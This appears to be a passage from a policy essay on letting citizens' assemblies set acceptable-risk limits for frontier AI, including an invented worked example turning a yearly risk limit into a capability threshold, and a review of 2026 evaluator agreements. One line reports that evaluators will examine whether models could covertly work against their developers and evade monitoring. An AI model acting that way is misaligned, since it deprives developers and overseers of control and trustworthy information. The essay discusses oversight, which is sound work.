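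A workable question might be: "What is the highest yearly chance of an attack killing at least 1,000 people that you would accept in return for this model's benefits?" One number may not be enough. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries more often limit the risk of death by setting several pairs of likelihood and severity than just one. Participants could likewise give separate limits for attacks that kill 1,000, 100,000 and ten million people, and those who especially dread a single huge disaster could make the last limit much stricter.

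Many industries also use two limits for the same harm. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. A company must keep reducing a risk between the two until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. Critics call this middle rule vague, and a company could dispute what a safeguard is worth. But if an assembly set only one limit, a developer would have no reason to reduce the risk from a model that was barely below it.

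### Briefing the participants and counting their answers

Participants need to hear what they would lose by setting a strict threshold. For a model that is good at biology, the briefing should cover the drug research it could speed up, the legitimate research questions that safeguards would block, and the patients who would wait longer for a treatment. Participants should also know whether a similar model is already available elsewhere, because withholding this one would then prevent less harm. Supporters and opponents of release could each write their own part of the briefing, as the two sides did in South Korea.

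The organizers should fix the voting rule before anyone votes, because choosing it after seeing the answers would in effect let them choose the limit. Suppose that, of 100 participants, 35 would accept a chance of catastrophe of at most one in 100,000, 25 would go as far as one in 10,000, and 40 as far as one in 1,000. Under simple majority rule, the limit would be one in 10,000, which 65 participants accept. Sixty-five is short of two-thirds, so a two-thirds rule would set the limit at one in 100,000, which is ten times stricter. There is a case for the stricter rule, since a catastrophe can't be undone.

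A limit should also expire. The forum post on a world assembly compares an early verdict on AI to one that a climate assembly might have reached in the early 1970s. That assembly might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and that climate change could wait, and politicians could have cited its conclusion for decades. A limit that lapses after, say, two years would avoid most of this problem.

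### Why the limit should not decide releases directly

A company could simply estimate a finished model's risk and compare it with the public's limit. Aviation and nuclear power work roughly like this, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for it. Koessler and colleagues would use the limit earlier, to help set capability thresholds, in three steps:

1. Define the risk threshold.
2. Build risk models, which trace the paths from a model's abilities to actual harm. A complete set is out of reach for a general-purpose technology, so a company would begin with a few key scenarios.
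3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back below.

From then on, evaluators test for the ability. US nuclear regulators similarly use general safety goals to decide whether plants need new equipment.

This approach helps companies set consistent thresholds. A company that sets its thresholds for hacking and biology separately may accept far more danger from one than from the other without noticing. If it works backwards from expected deaths for both, it can compare them. The approach also makes companies consider how likely harm is. In 2024, according to Koessler and colleagues, companies setting thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could possibly lead to large-scale harm. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse a model can't get access to it.

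Experts who set a threshold a year before a release can do the calculation without a launch date approaching, publish their assumptions, and revise the threshold when someone finds a mistake. Their estimate is still uncertain, though, and an estimate too poor to decide a release may also be too poor to set a threshold. Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds without fully determining them, so a company or regulator could add a margin of safety or consider evidence that the risk model leaves out.

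### An invented example

Suppose an assembly allows one model to add at most a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Experts think that 20 groups in the world are capable of attempting one, and that each has a 1% chance of trying in any year. That makes 0.2 expected attempts a year. All of these numbers are made up. For risks this small, the most that the model may add to each attempt's chance of success is:

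yearly limit ÷ expected attempts = 0.0001 ÷ (20 × 0.01) = 0.0005

This is 0.05 percentage points. To turn that into something an evaluator can test, suppose an attack has three stages: obtaining the materials, making the weapon and using it. Without the model, a group has a 20% chance of succeeding at the first stage, 10% at the second and 5% at the third. Its overall chance is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%. If the model helps only with making the weapon, it may raise the chance of success at that stage from 10% to at most 15%, which brings the overall chance to 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.15%. The capability threshold is therefore a 15% chance of success at the second stage with the model's help.

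The experts might be wrong about how often groups will try, so the table shows how the threshold changes if attempts are ten times less frequent or ten times more frequent, while the assembly's limit stays the same.

| Each group's yearly chance of trying | Expected attempts per year | Most the model may add to an attempt's chance of success | Highest allowed success rate in making the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
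| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.5 points | 60% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.05 points | 15% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.005 points | 10.5% |

The one-in-10,000 limit is a value judgment about how much danger people will accept for the sake of the benefits, so no discovery about terrorists could prove it wrong. The number of groups, their chance of trying and the success rates have true values, but they must be estimated from poor evidence, and specialists will disagree about them. The assumption that the model leaves the number of attempts unchanged is also doubtful, because groups that now consider a weapon too difficult might try once they have help.

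The assembly's limit and the experts' estimates affect the capability threshold equally, so experts can easily overrule the public, by accident or on purpose. If the assembly makes its limit ten times stricter and the experts then decide that attempts are ten times rarer than they had thought, the threshold doesn't move. A sensible precaution would be for the experts to publish their estimates, with the full range of disagreement, before they learn the assembly's limit.

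Measuring the ability is also hard. By the usual statistical standards, evaluators would need about 700 teams with the model and 700 without it to detect a rise from 10% to 15% reliably. To detect the overall rise from 0.1% to 0.15%, they would need nearly 80,000 teams on each side, even if anyone could safely stage the attacks. In practice, they would run smaller trials with harmless substitute tasks and rely heavily on judgment. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it's very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings tested.

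A developer could still release a model that exceeds the 15% mark if safeguards kept users' actual chance of success below that level. The developer would then have to show that the safeguards worked and that nobody could steal the weights.

### The developer's answer and the outside evaluators

Once the experts have proposed a threshold, the developer should say by a fixed date whether it accepts the proposal and, if not, why. OpenAI's two-paragraph reply to CIP's survey in 2023 shows how short a company's answer can be when nobody has specified what it must contain. A useful reply would state the threshold the company will use, who approved it, and the yearly risk the company thinks it implies.

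Someone then has to check what the company does. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its systems, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI within hours. Six days later, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depended on the findings. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month, Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising the alarm. If an assembly had set a threshold, that procedure could include telling the regulator and the assembly's members when a model passed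 it.

Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists topics the evaluators will examine, including whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch them. The list doesn't include whether OpenAI has set its capability thresholds in the right place.

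The access is also narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of evaluators, but concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the program doesn't meet the September commitment, which OpenAI didn't mention when it announced the agreements.

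A compliance review would have to settle disputes such as whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety framework. On 5 November, METR published a separate investigation, begun before the September pledge. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic's framework contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it "looks like" Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the framework.

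In a case like this, a company shouldn't have the final say on whether it has crossed its own threshold. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* considers it natural for an assembly to review afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. A panel could hear Cotra's reading and Anthropic's and decide which better fits the published text. But Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show others how to go faster. He may well be right, but a citizens' panel would need at least a few trusted people who had seen the unredacted findings.

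The choice of those people is disputed. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organizations share board members and have grown with money from the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI catastrophe. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. These ties are a good reason to let a panel choose some of its specialists from outside the field, including critics who think the danger is exaggerated. They don't prove that any finding is wrong, and a field this small will always have some overlap.

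Technical methods may somewhat reduce the need for trust. In August 2026, the evaluation institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts Google never saw, while hardware checks and redacted code protected Google's secrets. Google still controlled part of the system that others had to trust, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and the pilot left some things unverified. A method like this can help with a secret test, but it can't show a panel whether executives overruled their safety staff.

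### If a developer convened the assembly

A developer could start soonest because it already has the evidence and can write the resulting threshold into its safety framework without waiting for a law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also have partners who know how to recruit and brief participants.

The assembly's weaknesses are its limited independence and lack of binding force. A company that pays for the process and chooses the question can prevent the assembly from considering the model the company most wants to release. An outside committee could choose the question, and the company could promise in advance to adopt the assembly's limit or explain publicly why it won't. But OpenAI narrowed a pledge of employee-like access within two months, and a company would be under much more pressure to break its promise if the limit delayed a major product.

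A developer acting alone may also fear that its rivals will ignore the limit. If several developers adopt it together, they may face antitrust claims. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. In the accord, signed on 29 September, the six companies agreed with the White House to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may give them some legal protection. They also promised internal controls, an internal oversight team, outside assessments and a board committee to receive the reports. None of these four commitments gives the public a say in choosing a limit.

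### If an independent body did: Landemore and Tang's proposal

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the AI companies and national governments. Landemore advised OpenAI's grant program, and Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. They published the essay on 23 September, eleven days after Amodei and Altman made their pledges.

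Landemore and Tang argue that the chief executives can't slow down just by agreeing that they should, because each company fears its rivals, and the US and Chinese governments fear each other. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters who stay together will catch a stag and eat for days, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves for the hare only if he stops trusting the others. Here, the stag is AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

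On this view, the hunters need assurance that the others are staying at their posts. Outside evaluators can provide part of that assurance by checking what each company does. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators engaged by the companies, "judging against risk thresholds the labs themselves define", can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly that neither side controls would be more credible. This is a better reason for public involvement than general appeals to democracy, because it explains what a company would gain from accepting a limit it didn't choose.

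The argument depends on whether the stag hunt is the right comparison. A company or government that believes a decisive lead is worth more than shared safety, or that the danger is small, would break away even if it were certain everyone else would hold back, and no witness could change that. Anthropic's refusal to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally fits the stag hunt fairly well, because its stated worry is that others would carry on. It is much harder to know what the US and Chinese governments would do.

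Landemore, Sorota and Tang made the general case for random selection in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), published the same summer as CIP's risk survey. In August 2026, Landemore set out a three-tier plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Within months, chatbots would ask a large part of the world's population what AI should do and what it should never do. People would then discuss the resulting draft online. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly, with the United Nations as its natural convener. She appealed by name to Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg to help.

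The tiers are a reasonable answer to the problem of speed, since the world would have an interim text even if events moved too fast to finish the rest. Landemore concedes that the users of a few chatbots don't represent humanity, that a model may distort people's answers when it summarizes them, and that the companies would own the system. On distortion, she cites an investigation by The Economist in which the answers of many of 25 AI models reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in 88 countries. Company ownership is an especially serious problem for questions about risk, because hundreds of millions of people could be learning about a company's dangers from its own chatbot.

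The August plan would also produce a constitution for AI. The question "What should it never be allowed to do?" is closer to a capability threshold than most questions the companies have asked, but it leaves out likelihood. The September essay comes closer to addressing acceptable risk because it is about the pace of development.

An independent assembly would have little binding force. Landemore compares its text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce and many signatories violate, though governments and campaigners still cite it. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to chips. Such pressure may work over decades, but a company can release a model next month.

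Some of the infrastructure for gathering public input exists. Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a global assembly was being set up to focus initially on climate. By September 2026, a campaign called Citizens' Track on AI was running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies and had sent recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI governance. Neither the assembly nor the campaign has the right to see a developer's secret test results, so an assembly of this type would depend on evaluators who do.

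### If a government did: Frazier's council

A government can compel a company to hand over evidence and obey a limit. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a milder form of pressure. A "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organizations and any members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to offer models trained on one of the three.

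The council would choose constitutions, not thresholds, so it would extend the developers' earlier programs without changing their subject. Its design could still help with risk, because its members would already be trained and could meet quickly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, could convene them if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate, and the same arrangement would work if a model approached a capability threshold.

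The contract condition would work less well for risk thresholds. Frazier would let companies sell other customers models trained to different standards. That is fine for behavior, because a government office still gets the behavior it asked for, but an attacker would use whichever model was most helpful. A limit on the risk of mass-casualty attacks protects people only if it covers every version a developer releases, which probably requires a law. The briefing would also need a different author, because Frazier has government and industry experts compile the training materials, and both groups have an interest in the answer.

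Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block models that pose unacceptable risk, and such a law could make a public limit enforceable. His June 2026 version also included mandatory outside testing, modeled on aircraft inspections, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Regulators would need a definition of "unacceptable", and an assembly would be better at supplying one than at inspecting a model. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a range of weaker arrangements. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure when a model fails a safety test. They could also agree to pause together or submit to a common auditor, and in the strongest version the law requires them to stop. An assembly's limit could be used in any of these, so organizers wouldn't have to wait for legislation.

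Governments aren't fully independent either, since one that wants to win a race against another country has a reason to choose a loose limit or a question likely to get the answer it wants. South Korea dealt with the problem of independence partly by giving the process to a committee of outside nominees. For AI, the most promising arrangement seems to be a similar division, in which an independent committee runs the assembly, a government promises in advance to act on the result or explain to parliament why it didn't, and developers open their evidence to evaluators they didn't choose. This would be slower than a company forum. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* counts that partly as an advantage, since deliberation may slow decisions just enough to take safety into account. In an emergency, though, officials would have to apply a limit that the assembly had set earlier.

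### Accepting a risk for people abroad

Even in a perfectly run assembly, 100 Americans who accepted the one chance in 10,000 from the example above would be accepting most of the danger on behalf of people whom nobody asked. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and a pathogen released with an American model's help could kill people anywhere. Americans would also get an unusually large share of the benefits, since the companies, their investors and many of their best-paid employees are in the United States.

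A national assembly has a better claim to refuse a risk than to accept one. If Americans set a strict limit, people in Kenya lose some benefits or get them later, which can lead to deaths if the benefit is a medicine. But those losses are usually easier to reverse than a pandemic. One possible rule would be to hold assemblies in many countries and adopt the strictest limit any of them chose, but that would let one very cautious country decide for the world. A global assembly avoids this by combining everyone's answers, but the majority could outvote whole regions. Landemore would report regional differences openly. She expects, for example, more emphasis on precaution in the West and more on development in Africa and India.

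Countries without leading AI companies could also enforce their own risk limits. In an article summarized in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and testing before release. Their publics would then have some influence over American developers. These conditions wouldn't cover a model that a company trained and used only in the United States.

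### Commitments by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have committed to letting a public assembly set a risk limit, although a smaller pledge may have gone unnoticed. Landemore's and Tang's ideas have attracted attention in policy circles, including a podcast and an interview with Frazier in October, but Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg are not known to have replied publicly. The companies' main commitments were about evaluators.

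On 4 December, representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the London launch of ten principles for responsible AI, which grew out of a meeting held by King Charles. Under the principles, humans must always stay in control of the technology because the "stakes are ultimate", according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. This resembles a risk threshold without numbers, as does Altman's remark that a loss of control would be unacceptable.

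The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told a parliamentary committee that week that he wanted to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI, for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027. The agreement could include a shared limit on risk. Organizers could hold assemblies in several countries first if governments asked them to start in the first half of the year, since South Korea's participants reached their decision in little more than a month.
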